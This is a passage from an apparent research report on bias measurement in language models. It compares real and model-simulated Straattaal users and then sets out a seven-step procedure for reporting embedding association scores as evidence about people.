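Relative to standard Dutch, real users of Straattaal rated it about 21 points more favourably on a 100-point scale than non-users did. When models simulated the two groups, the difference was 68 points, and all seven models rated Straattaal above standard Dutch when answering as users. Real users and non-users didn't differ significantly in how strongly they associated Straattaal with a migration background, but telling a model to answer as a user weakened its association.

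The human comparison has a weakness, because 21 of the 83 participants changed their answer about whether they used Straattaal, leaving only 20 consistent users. Still, the simulated users seem to exaggerate group loyalty. A researcher who used them instead of a survey would have reported a difference about three times too large on one question and a difference that the survey didn't detect on another.

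### A procedure for reporting a score as evidence about people

Each of these steps guards against at least one of the failures described in this report:

1. **Name the population and describe the text.** State who wrote the training material, when, and how the developers filtered it. If the model has had later training, say so. For a model trained on pages that Reddit users chose, "the public" is too broad a description.

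2. **Fix the word lists and prompts in advance.** As the door and curtain example showed, a free choice of words allows almost any result. Registering the plan publicly helps, but *ML-EAT* warns that this works less well than in studies of people, because anyone can quickly run a test on a public model before registering it. Keeping one word list or model untouched until the plan is final would make the registration more credible. People from the population should also check the words, as Dutch speakers did for the Straattaal study.

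3. **Check that the words are common enough.** Report how often each name appears in the training text, if that is available, and how many pieces the model splits it into. Without this check, a researcher can mistake a lack of data about a group for a negative attitude towards it.

4. **Check for anisotropy.** Report the average similarity of random words and the share of the variance in the largest component. If the vectors are as crowded as those of the smallest GPT-2, choose a repair using non-social words only.

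5. **Use several wordings and publish every result.** An average would have hidden the reversal in CLIP. Give the spread across wordings alongside the average, and don't claim a direction that depends on the phrasing.

6. **Report all three levels.** Level 1 alone suggested a revival of gender bias in the 1990s that the separate results don't clearly support. Include the raw similarities to enough decimal places to show the gap.

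7. **Compare the score with human data from the named population.** Use the same words or pictures and people from the same country and period, and report the sign of any correlation. Volunteers on an American website can't validate a claim about Dutch speakers, and a simulated respondent can't validate a claim about anyone. If no human data exist, as with the books of the 1850s, limit the claim to the text. "Arts words were closer to female terms in English-language books from the 1850s" is a claim that the vectors can support, while "people in the 1850s thought of the arts as feminine" needs other evidence.
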